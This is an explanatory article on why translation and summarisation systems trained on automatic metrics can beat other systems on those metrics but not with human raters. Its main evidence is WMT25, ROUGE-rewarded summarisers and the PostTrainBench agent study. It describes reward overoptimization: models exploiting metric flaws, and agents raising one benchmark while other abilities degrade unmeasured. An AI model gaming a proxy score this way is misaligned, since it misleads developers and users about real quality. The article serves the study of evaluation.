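# Why models trained on automatic quality metrics can beat expert-built systems on those metrics but not with human raters

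## What do metrics, LLM judges and human raters measure?

Developers of translation systems, summarisers, chat assistants and other software that writes text need to know whether a new version writes better than the old one. Human raters are slow and expensive, so most comparisons rely on automatic metrics, which are procedures that score a text without a human reading it. Researchers accept a metric when its scores correlate with human ratings on past outputs. They can then also use it as a target, by training a model to raise the score or by generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores highest.

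A metric-trained model, meaning one trained on an automatic quality metric, can score higher on that metric than an expert pipeline, a system that specialists designed for the task without tuning it to the metric. Human raters who compare the two may report a smaller gain, no gain or a loss, as happened at the 2025 round of the main machine translation competition. How to interpret this disagreement depends on what each evaluation method measures and how developers used the metric in the system. Much of the evidence comes from translation, where researchers have checked metrics against human ratings every year since 2007.

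### Automatic metrics

The simplest metrics count shared words. BLEU compares a system's translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. It computes the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE, the usual counterpart in summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the summary. If the reference is "He bought a car" and the system writes "He purchased an automobile", they share only the word "He", so BLEU is close to zero even though the translation is correct.

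Such scores also reflect the faults of the reference. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined error annotations from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and found that the human reference did not come first in any of the three language pairs in the 2024 data. From English to German, the two references placed sixth and ninth of 19. A system can therefore lose points for differing from the reference even when its translation is better.

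Learned metrics replace the word count with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. COMET, the best known, encodes the source, the output and the reference as vectors and computes a score from them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET's 2022 version learned largely from ratings of the 2017 to 2019 competitions, so it now scores output from systems much stronger than those in its training data. MetricX-25, a newer metric, is a 12-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on ratings from 2015 to 2023.

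Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. COMETKiwi, a metric related to COMET, uses only the source and the output. This matters for tuning because a new text has no reference translation, so a developer who wants to pick the best of several candidates needs a metric that works without one.

A reward model is a network that developers train to predict human preferences, usually from pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a person chose. They then use its score to train another model.

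An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two, and it needs no special training. The pairwise prompt in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) calls the model an "expert, impartial bilingual translation evaluator" and tells it to ignore which candidate is labelled A. TransRubric, a tool from the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), instead has the judge list each error with its type and severity and give a score from 0 to 100.

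Reward models and metrics come from different research communities, but Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that they are much the same kind of function. Both score how good a generated text is, with human judgment as the standard. Reward models are used to guide training and metrics to report progress, but the same function could do either.

Part of Gehrmann's evidence is that a metric can serve as a reward model. One test used the hard translation pairs of a reward-model benchmark. From English into Chinese, COMETKiwi, a three-year-old network with 550 million parameters, picked the translation that humans had rated higher in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, COMETKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. In a second test, on whether a summary's content came from the article, a purpose-built metric correlated with human ratings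 at 0.59, and no prompted language model scored above 0.50.

Gehrmann notes that a metric tends to measure one aspect of one task, whereas a reward model has to cover many tasks and things like whether a refusal was appropriate. Gehrmann also advises against merging the two fields, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The similarity between metrics and reward models matters more here, because results from optimising a reward model are evidence about optimising a translation metric, and vice versa.

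### Human ratings

The simplest human judgment is a pairwise choice, in which a person reads two outputs for the same input and picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, works this way. A choice is quick to make, but it doesn't show why the rater made it.

Translation research has largely moved to marking errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, assign it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grade its severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out the standard weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to mark. A segment (a sentence or short paragraph) gets the sum of its error points, averaged over annotators, and a system gets the average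 over its segments, so lower scores are better. The weight of 5 for major errors is a convention, chosen after testing values from 1 to 10 because it best combined stable rankings with the power to separate systems.

Results also depend on who the raters are. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, one human translation ranked last of ten in the competition's own ratings, made by a mix of researchers and translators, but third when professionals marked errors.

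MQM is expensive, so *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter protocol, ESA. Raters mark minor and major errors without naming a category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. A German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data into a computer scored 70, and a sentence in which chard became lard scored 17. In a test on 12 systems and a human reference, ESA put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. Error counts were much less stable than the order, since the earlier campaign found 3.37 errors per segment and a rerun of MQM with other professionals found 0.53.

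The newest variant shows several translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators took 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on the screen, down from 77.8 with one, and that the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The ten translators in the study, one of them human, had average scores ranging from 64.5 to 83.2, so a 17-point gap is nearly as large as the difference between the best and the worst. A few human ratings therefore reveal very little about which translator is better, and a comparison needs hundreds.

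### From wins to a ranking

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or a judge picks one system's output over another's, commonly with a tie counting as half a win. It depends on the opponent: a 70% win rate against a weak baseline may mean less than 45% against the best system available. To put many systems on one scale, leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and assumes that

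P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two strengths. The difference a − b is then the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 and 1.5, and their logarithms are 1.10 and 0.41. With C at zero, B sits at 0.41 and A at about 1.50, and the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is 82% of the time, even if the two have never met. When they have met and the record is different, a fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the whole set of results most probable.

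The model gives each system a single number, so it can't represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These numbers are only relative, so every system on the list could be poor. Zouhar and colleagues criticize such rankings for being harder to interpret than a plain average of scores. The equation works equally well on votes from people and votes from an LLM judge, so readers can't tell from a leaderboard's format which kind it used.

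Reward models commonly use the same equation to compare texts instead of systems. The network scores each of two answers, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. A score difference of 1.10 corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer three times out of four.

### How a metric enters a system

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, the metric scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Gehrmann traces this practice in text generation to work from about 2016 that used word-overlap scores as the reward. Models learned to produce disfluent text that scored high. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem, and researchers later tried learned metrics such as BLEURT as rewards. A score used as a reward is called a proxy score because it stands in for the quality the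 developer wants. Continuing to optimize it after quality stops rising is called overoptimization.

In preference training, a metric or an LLM judge labels one of two outputs as better, and an algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the model's probability of writing the better one relative to the worse one. The training itself need not use a score, but the model still learns from the metric's or judge's choices, so it is as much a metric-trained model as one that had a metric for its reward.

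The remaining routes leave the model's weights alone. In best-of-n, the system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round the missing reference by letting the candidates serve as references for one another. For candidates y₁ to yₙ and a metric M, each candidate y gets the score

[M(y, y₁) + … + M(y, yₙ)] / n,

and the system returns the candidate with the highest average. The idea is that a translation close to most of the others is unlikely to contain a freak error. But "close" means close according to M, so with COMET as M the procedure picks the output that COMET scores best against the rest. Developers can also combine the routes, for instance by training a model on its own best-of-n outputs.

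### Agreement on texts and agreement on systems

A metric can agree with human raters about individual texts or about whole systems. Text-level agreement is about whether, for two translations of the same passage, the one with the higher metric score also has the higher human score. System-level agreement is about whether average metric scores over a whole test set rank the systems in the same order as average human scores. Metrics generally agree with raters better at the system level, a result that *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) traces back to 2017. Averaging over hundreds of texts cancels out random errors in the metric's scores.

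The table shows agreement with human raters in the last two WMT evaluations. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are the official ones as reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. ChrF is an overlap metric that compares characters instead of words. The system columns give the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human raters do, adjusted for statistical certainty. The two text columns use different measures, so their numbers can be compared only within a column.

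| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Texts, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1, then Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025 GPT-4.1 ranked first among about 45 metrics at the system level but below chrF at the text level. At the text level it did no better than a control that was given only the translation, without the source or a reference, and reached 0.494. By 2026 the best LLM judges also led at the text level. Outside translation, *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Nimah, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that UniEval, a metric built to follow human notions of quality, did not always do better than BLEU at comparing systems.

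A metric can be good enough to rank systems on a leaderboard and still be a bad training target, because the two uses depend on different kinds of agreement with human ratings. Comparing systems depends on system-level agreement. Training mostly depends on text-level agreement, since best-of-n and DPO both compare outputs for the same input. Gehrmann suggests that neglect of the text level may be one reason why benchmark scores for reward models predict so poorly how well the resulting models do.

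System-level agreement between a metric and human raters also holds only for the kind of system in the sample. Here are ten hypothetical translation systems, A to J, that were not tuned to the metric, and an eleventh, K, that was trained on it.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84.1 |
| B | 88 | 83.6 |
| C | 85 | 82.9 |
| D | 83 | 82.5 |
| E | 80 | 81.8 |
| F | 78 | 81.2 |
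| G | 75 | 80.6 |
| H | 71 | 79.4 |
| I | 66 | 78.1 |
| J | 60 | 76.5 |
| K (trained on the metric) | 73 | 86.0 |

The metric orders all 45 pairs of the first ten systems correctly, so a paper could fairly report perfect system-level agreement on them. K ranks first on the metric but eighth with the raters, so the metric gets seven of K's ten pairings wrong. The metric is still right on 87% of all 55 pairs, but K's developers can learn almost nothing from that figure about how K compares with the other systems, which is the one question they care about. More test data would not help, because the metric systematically overrates K and averaging does not remove a systematic error.

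Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2025 data. They recomputed system-level agreement using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Agreement rose for the metrics that developers tune to, from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25. It barely changed for chrF (0.789 to 0.786) and GPT-4.1 (0.849 to 0.840). But it rose even more, from 0.572 to 0.684, for the control that takes only the translation as input, which it is very unlikely anyone tunes to. That control shares a base network with COMET-22 and was trained on ratings from the same competition, so tuning to COMET may have raised the scores it gives too.

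Related metrics tend to give correlated scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), COMETKiwi and xCOMET, a later, related metric, correlated at 0.709 on Czech–German texts, and two LLM judges correlated at 0.732. xCOMET correlated with the two judges at only 0.403 and 0.436. The usual safeguard against tuning to a metric is to report a held-out one, which played no part in training or output selection. A developer who tunes to COMETKiwi can report xCOMET as the held-out metric, but it is a much weaker check than an LLM judge or a human rater would be.

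## What happened at the 2025 machine translation evaluation?

In 2025 the organisers of WMT's general translation task ranked the same systems twice, first with automatic metrics and then with human raters. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model trained to score well on translation metrics, led the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that raters also judged. Raters ranked it level with the best systems in Korean and Italian and in the middle in Japanese, and scored it close to zero out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) shows the two rankings side by side for each language pair.

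### The contest

Thirty-six teams entered. The organisers added 24 systems: 20 general-purpose language models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial translation services, and one older translation model. Entrants could compete in a constrained track, which required open weights and a final model of at most 20 billion parameters. Constrained systems competed for their own title but also appear in the overall ranking.

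The organisers deliberately made the test hard. For news, social media posts and transcribed speech, they ran a model that estimates difficulty from the source text alone and kept the documents it rated hardest. They had too little literary material to select this way, and the English literary texts were two chapters of one amateur story.

Raters could not read the output of 60 systems, so the organizers used an automatic score called AutoRank to choose which ones to show them. For each language pair, they selected the eight top-ranked constrained systems, then added the top-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. The raters ranged from professional translators to paid bilingual crowdworkers. They judged translations of the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, using the ESA protocol for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

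The human evaluation gives each system a range of ranks. A range of 8–12 means a significance test could not distinguish the system from its neighbours in those ranks. The ranking also includes the professional translation of each text, treated like any other entry.

### How AutoRank works

AutoRank combines five scores. Three come from the trained metrics XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, which use a reference translation, and COMETKiwi-XL, which does not. The other two come from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which are given an ESA-style prompt and no reference. The organisers mixed these types so that each would compensate for the others' weaknesses.

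The five scores have different scales, so the first step makes them comparable. If x is a system's average score on one metric over the whole test set, then

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile),

where the median, the best score and the 25th percentile are taken over all systems in that language pair. Dividing by the distance to the 25th percentile, and not to the worst system, keeps one broken entry from squeezing all the others together. The second step averages z over the five metrics with equal weights, which gives each system a single number Z. The third step stretches these numbers onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems:

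AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (Z_best − Z) / (Z_best − Z_worst).

An AutoRank of 4.0 therefore measures how far a system is behind the leader, not its place in the table, so even the second-place system can have a score of 4.0.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* contains the raw scores of 37 systems for English into Egyptian Arabic, which is enough to redo the calculation. MetricX predicts errors, so the organisers print its scores with a minus sign to make higher better in every row.

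| Metric | Median | Best − 25th percentile | Shy-hunyuan-MT | z | GPT-4.1 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-XL | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.658 | 0.80 | 0.534 | −0.14 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.388 | 0.84 | 0.265 | 0.11 |
| MetricX-24 | −8.5 | 4.2 | −5.7 | 0.67 | −7.8 | 0.17 |
| Judge: Command A | 67.7 | 21.3 | 76.3 | 0.40 | 78.4 | 0.50 |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 75.0 | 0.38 | 84.1 | 0.70 |
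| Average (Z) | | | | 0.62 | | 0.27 |

The worst entry, Mistral-7B, has a Z of −1.68. GPT-4.1's AutoRank is therefore 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.27) / (0.62 + 1.68), or 6.5, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's is 1.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's whole lead over GPT-4.1 comes from the three trained metrics, since both judges scored GPT-4.1 higher. One of those judges was GPT-4.1 itself, but the other, Command A, also scored it above Shy-hunyuan-MT. An AutoRank based on the two judges alone would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, GPT-4.1 second and Shy-hunyuan-MT eighth.

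The organisers used none of these five metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that they work in those languages. AutoRank for these two languages is just chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts shared words.

The organisers warned about inflated scores when they released the automatic ranking, before they had any results from human raters. Some teams had optimised their models for the metrics in AutoRank, either in training or when choosing outputs. The organisers averaged several metrics to limit the inflation, but they acknowledged in the preliminary report that learned metrics tend to correlate with one another and that teams may also have trained on LLM judges.

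### What the raters found

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 of the 16 language pairs. With professional translators included in the ranking, it shared first place in 10.

The table shows eight of the 16 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in all of them except Bhojpuri. Korean scores are MQM error points with a minus sign, so the score closest to zero is best.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Professional translation |
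|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 92.6 |

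The automatic ranking, AutoRank, overstated how well Shy-hunyuan-MT did against its competitors. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on AutoRank in 15 of 16 language pairs, but on average human score in only two, Chinese and Korean. In the 15 pairs where raters also scored GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT beat it in 14 on AutoRank and six on average human score. Several of the differences in human scores are too small to be significant.

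Still, this 7-billion-parameter system translated very well. It was the best constrained system in 10 language pairs, and its average human rank of 5.6 was behind only Gemini (2.3) and GPT-4.1 (4.4) among the machine systems. Human raters scored it higher than the professional translation in seven of the 15 pairs that had one.

A second annotation of the Serbian translations supports the favourable view. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents for nine of the entries, marking errors and unusually idiomatic passages. Errors covered 5.8% of the words in Gemini's translations, 7.0% in Shy-hunyuan-MT's, 7.8% in the professional translator's and 8.3% in GPT-4.1's. Idiomatic passages covered 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations and under 1% in GPT-4.1's. These results are too close to rank the entries using one annotator and 40 documents, but a model that had only learned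 to exploit a metric would be unlikely to do this well under close reading.

### How much of the drop the reward explains

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers first fine-tuned Tencent's Hunyuan-7B on translations from several leading language models. They then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several translations of the same text and reinforces the ones above the group's average. Kocmi and colleagues report that these scores came from XCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek V3 using the GEMBA judging prompt. AutoRank included a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and its two judges used a prompt from the GEMBA family.

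The organisers write that the discrepancy "may be due to" this reward, and they note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. In their list of limitations, they state more firmly that using metrics in training gave such models artificially higher scores. Neither claim is based on an experiment. Nobody entered a version of the model trained only through the first phase, so the competition can't show how much the reward affected either ranking.

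The scores for English into Czech fit the explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored clearly higher than Gemini on all three trained metrics, including 0.639 against 0.574 on XCOMET. The two judges put Gemini ahead, by 0.1 and 2.1 points, and so did the human raters, by 1.6. But the trained metrics matched the raters better when Shy-hunyuan-MT was compared with GPT-4.1. Both judges scored GPT-4.1 slightly higher, while the trained metrics and the raters put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead, the raters by more than six points.

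The extra test sets that outside researchers contributed give a similar hint. One, RoCS-MT, consists of Reddit posts full of misspellings and slang. Its makers score translations with COMETKiwi, and they noticed that the metric rewarded some systems for copying a stretched word like "mooooorreeee" without translating it. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on this test in Icelandic, Russian and Serbian, while Gemini came second, thirteenth and tenth. On a Russian test of 465 hand-written items, each aimed at a particular linguistic difficulty, Gemini shared first place and Shy-hunyuan-MT came fifth.

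#### Egyptian Arabic is a different problem

The gap between 3.2 and 77.0 is weak evidence about the reward, because the task asked for Egyptian Arabic and many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Raters had instructions to mark a translation in the wrong language as one long error and give it 0. Half of the 18 systems in this language pair scored below 4, including a commercial translation service and two small general-purpose models that the organisers had added. Gemini got 88.4 on the story and 0.9 on the news, which suggests that it switched to Modern Standard Arabic for news articles.

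The trained metrics seem to have rewarded this mistake. The three machine systems with the best human scores, GPT-4.1, Command A and Gemini, all had COMETKiwi scores at or below the median, while the commercial service outscored GPT-4.1 on all three trained metrics but got 1.7 from the raters. A system could therefore score higher on these metrics by writing the wrong variety of Arabic, even if nobody had tuned it to them. Optimising for such a metric may well make a model more likely to do this, but the Arabic results can't separate that effect from the bias already in the metrics.

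The LLM judges did little better, even though their prompt named the target language. They gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 76 points on average and the professional Egyptian translation 73, while the human raters gave the two 3.2 and 78.5.

The results for Bhojpuri and Maasai are also inconclusive. AutoRank used only chrF++, an overlap metric, for both languages. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked low on chrF++ and last with the raters, as expected if its advantage came from the learned metrics. In Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with the raters, but even the professional translation scored below 10, so the order of systems there means very little.

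#### Japanese

The Japanese results are better evidence because no choice of dialect complicates them. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank but 8–12 with the human raters. Much of the Japanese result, however, comes from how a few systems handled the one literary text, two chapters of fan fiction. Raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 84.3 on speech, about the same as the professional translation's 84.2, but 75.6 on the story, where the professional translation got 94.5. In2x, which was second on AutoRank among the systems the raters saw, got 60.8 on the story and between 81 and 84 on everything else. On news and social media posts, Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed Gemini by a smaller margin of four to six points.

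#### The same model before and after tuning

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of Cohere's general model, Command A. Cohere built a tuned version for the evaluation, CommandA-WMT, and the organisers also entered the original. CommandA-WMT was tuned with preference training on filtered data and reasoned step by step before translating. It then used MBR decoding with MetricX, which is related to one of AutoRank's metrics, to choose among up to 20 candidates. Human raters judged both versions in eight language pairs.

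| Language pair | AutoRank, before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
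| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

Tuning improved AutoRank in all eight language pairs and the human score in six. In Czech, the gain was large on both measures. In Italian, the tuned version moved well past Gemini and GPT-4.1 on AutoRank, but its human score rose by 2.3 points and stayed more than three points below theirs. In Czech–German, AutoRank improved while the human score fell slightly but significantly. In Arabic, tuning cut the human score by more than half, presumably because the tuned model used less Egyptian Arabic.

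GemTrans, a Google system built on Gemma 3 and trained with rewards based on translation metrics, showed a similar pattern. In the five language pairs where raters also scored the untuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma, GemTrans always had the better AutoRank. Its human score was higher in four of them, by 0.6 to 5.8 points, and 2.4 points lower in Czech.

Both teams changed several things at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the metric. They do suggest that tuning at WMT25 usually made translations somewhat better but raised automatic scores by more than the translations had improved. In three of the 13 comparisons, including the Arabic one, human ratings were lower even though automatic scores were higher.

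### Who the other systems were

Some other entries that used metrics scored very well with human raters. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Marco team, combined reinforcement learning with MBR decoding and a trained reranker. Raters placed it first outright in English–Chinese, although its AutoRank was only 4.2, and it shared first place in English–Ukrainian with Gemini and Wenyiil, another system that used MBR. Laniqo, which fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model and selected its outputs with MBR and quality estimation, did much worse with raters. In Italian, its AutoRank of 7.6 was slightly better than Claude 4's 8.4, but its human score was 53.4 against Claude's 72.1. We can't predict much about how raters will score a system just from knowing that it used a metric, but we do know that its scores on related metrics are a poor guide to its human scores.

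Most of the entries that overtook Shy-hunyuan-MT in the human ranking were either large general-purpose language models with unpublished training methods or professional translators. WMT25 therefore shows that metric-trained systems can lead on metrics and trail with human raters. It is much weaker evidence of how they compare with software that specialists designed by hand for one task.

The closest example of such software is Erlendur, an English–Icelandic system from the company Miðeind. It uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to pick out key terms in the source text, looks them up in an English–Icelandic dictionary, and adds the entries to the translation prompt. A separate model that Miðeind built for Icelandic then corrects the grammar. Miðeind did not fine-tune the language model, and its description of the system doesn't mention optimising for any metric. On AutoRank, where lower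 is better, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.0 and Erlendur 2.2. Human raters gave Erlendur 68.3 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 63.2, a significant difference, and scored the professional translation about 20 points above both. This result fits the pattern exactly, but it covers only one language pair.

The organisers required the translators who produced the human benchmark to work from scratch, without editing machine output. They also note that the translations were revised less than a published book would be. The professional translations ranked first or tied for first in only six of 15 language pairs, but they came from one round of agency work and don't show the best that people can do.

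### What WMT26 changed

Because AutoRank determined which systems the raters would see, a system that the metrics underrated could be dropped before anyone read its output. This nearly happened in Egyptian Arabic to IRB-MT, an off-the-shelf 12-billion-parameter model that revises its own drafts. It ranked 22nd of 37 on AutoRank and reached the raters only because it took one of the eight places for constrained systems. The raters scored it at 51.9, while the top four systems on AutoRank all scored below 4. Several larger models with better automatic scores than IRB-MT received no human rating.

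For 2026 the organisers removed this step. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that raters would evaluate every system, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The WMT (2026) rules allow exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if far too many teams enter, for the weakest unconstrained ones. Under these rules there will be no preliminary ranking by metrics, and raters will compare translations side by side. The rules also encourage human translators to post-edit machine output. They still recommend Hunyuan to new teams as a starting point, and offer a tutorial for it, because Shy-hunyuan-MT was the top constrained system of 2025.

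The human evaluation covered 48 systems and 23 language pairs, with 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors, according to *In the Blind* (2026), which recomputes results from the released ratings.

Developers have been changing their metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, replaces XCOMET and MetricX with GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge for its main WMT26 results, because the two metrics no longer correlate well with human evaluation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes an entry that generates a pool of candidate translations for each passage and has LLM judges vote on them in a round-robin. A team that selects its outputs this way is optimizing for the judges, as earlier teams did for COMET, so a ranking by LLM judges would now need the same caution as AutoRank.

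*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge to rank the 2026 systems without any human labels. Post-edited human translations came first or second in every language pair that included them, with a mean rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3. The judge may have preferred the post-edited translations because they were more polished, or equally because it was lenient towards wording close to the source, which is common in edited machine output. Its developers say that only human judgments could distinguish between the two explanations.

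It is not yet clear whether the 2025 gap between automatic scores and human rankings recurred. Agreement figures that cover all the systems can't settle this, because they can be high even when one entry is badly misplaced. We would need to see each metric-trained entry's automatic score next to its human rank, as in the 2025 tables.

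## How do metric-trained systems compare with expert-built ones in other tasks?

Outside translation, few studies have human raters compare a metric-trained system with an expert-built one. Most compare a model with an earlier version of itself or report only automatic scores. These studies still give some idea of when people judge higher-scoring output to be better.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

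The best-known early case is a network that summarises news articles. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of it in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. One used ordinary supervised training, learning to predict each next word of a reference summary. Another used reinforcement learning with a reward of ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference, with gaps allowed.

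For each article, the network in this second version writes two summaries. It builds ŷ by always taking the most probable next word, and s by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If r is the ROUGE-L score, training minimises

[r(ŷ) − r(s)] × log p(s).

When the random summary s scores higher than ŷ, the bracket is negative and training makes s more probable, while a lower score makes s less probable. A grammatical error affects this formula only if it reduces the overlap with the reference.

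The third version minimised a weighted sum of both losses. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE scores in the table and the lowest human ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button said he finished ahead of a rival in a race he never started, and ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." The summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised version's summary. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

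When trained with the same reward plus the supervised loss, the model scored higher than the supervised one on both ROUGE and human ratings, although the differences in human ratings are small and reported without a significance test. The supervised loss heavily penalizes fragments like "And." because they are improbable as the next words of a real summary.

The closest thing to an expert-built system in this experiment was a rule that copies the first three sentences of the article, where journalists usually put the main news. It scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than the supervised network but lower than both networks trained with the reward. The crowdworkers didn't rate its summaries, so we don't know whether people would have preferred them to those of all three networks.

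*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only network out of its comparisons because that network was known to produce summaries that were hard to read. This later paper's system used a ROUGE reward only to choose which sentences of the article to keep, and a second network, trained with supervision, rewrote them. On 100 articles, crowdworkers preferred its summaries, for both relevance and readability, to those of an earlier network that specialists had designed for summarisation and trained without a ROUGE reward. The design probably helped, since a reward used only to select sentences is unlikely to garble them.

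### One benchmark against general training

More recently, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with the teams that do post-training, which turns raw language models into assistants. It gave each agent a small base model, one benchmark score to raise, and ten hours on a single GPU. The agents could use any training method and any data except the test questions.

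An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, while Google's post-trained release scored 67%. An agent also reached 91% with SmolLM3-3B, compared with 84% for the official release, which Hugging Face had trained specifically to use tools. Rank and colleagues list a third win, 33% against 31% on a set of 448 science questions, but two points is within sampling error for a test of that size.

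The function-calling test shows why such narrow tuning works. The model gets a request and a description of a software function, and has to write a valid call with exactly the right arguments. The four base models averaged 1.5%. Base models often fail such tests because they answer in the wrong format, which ordinary fine-tuning on examples can fix quickly. Google had to build one model for conversation, reasoning, coding, many languages and safety. The agent could let all of those get worse without the benchmark showing it, because each tuned model was tested only on the task it was tuned for.

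Averaged over all seven benchmarks and four base models, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, while the official releases scored 51.1%. Prompting the base models with a few worked examples gave 18.1%. These figures will soon be out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before Opus 4.6, scored only 9.9%.

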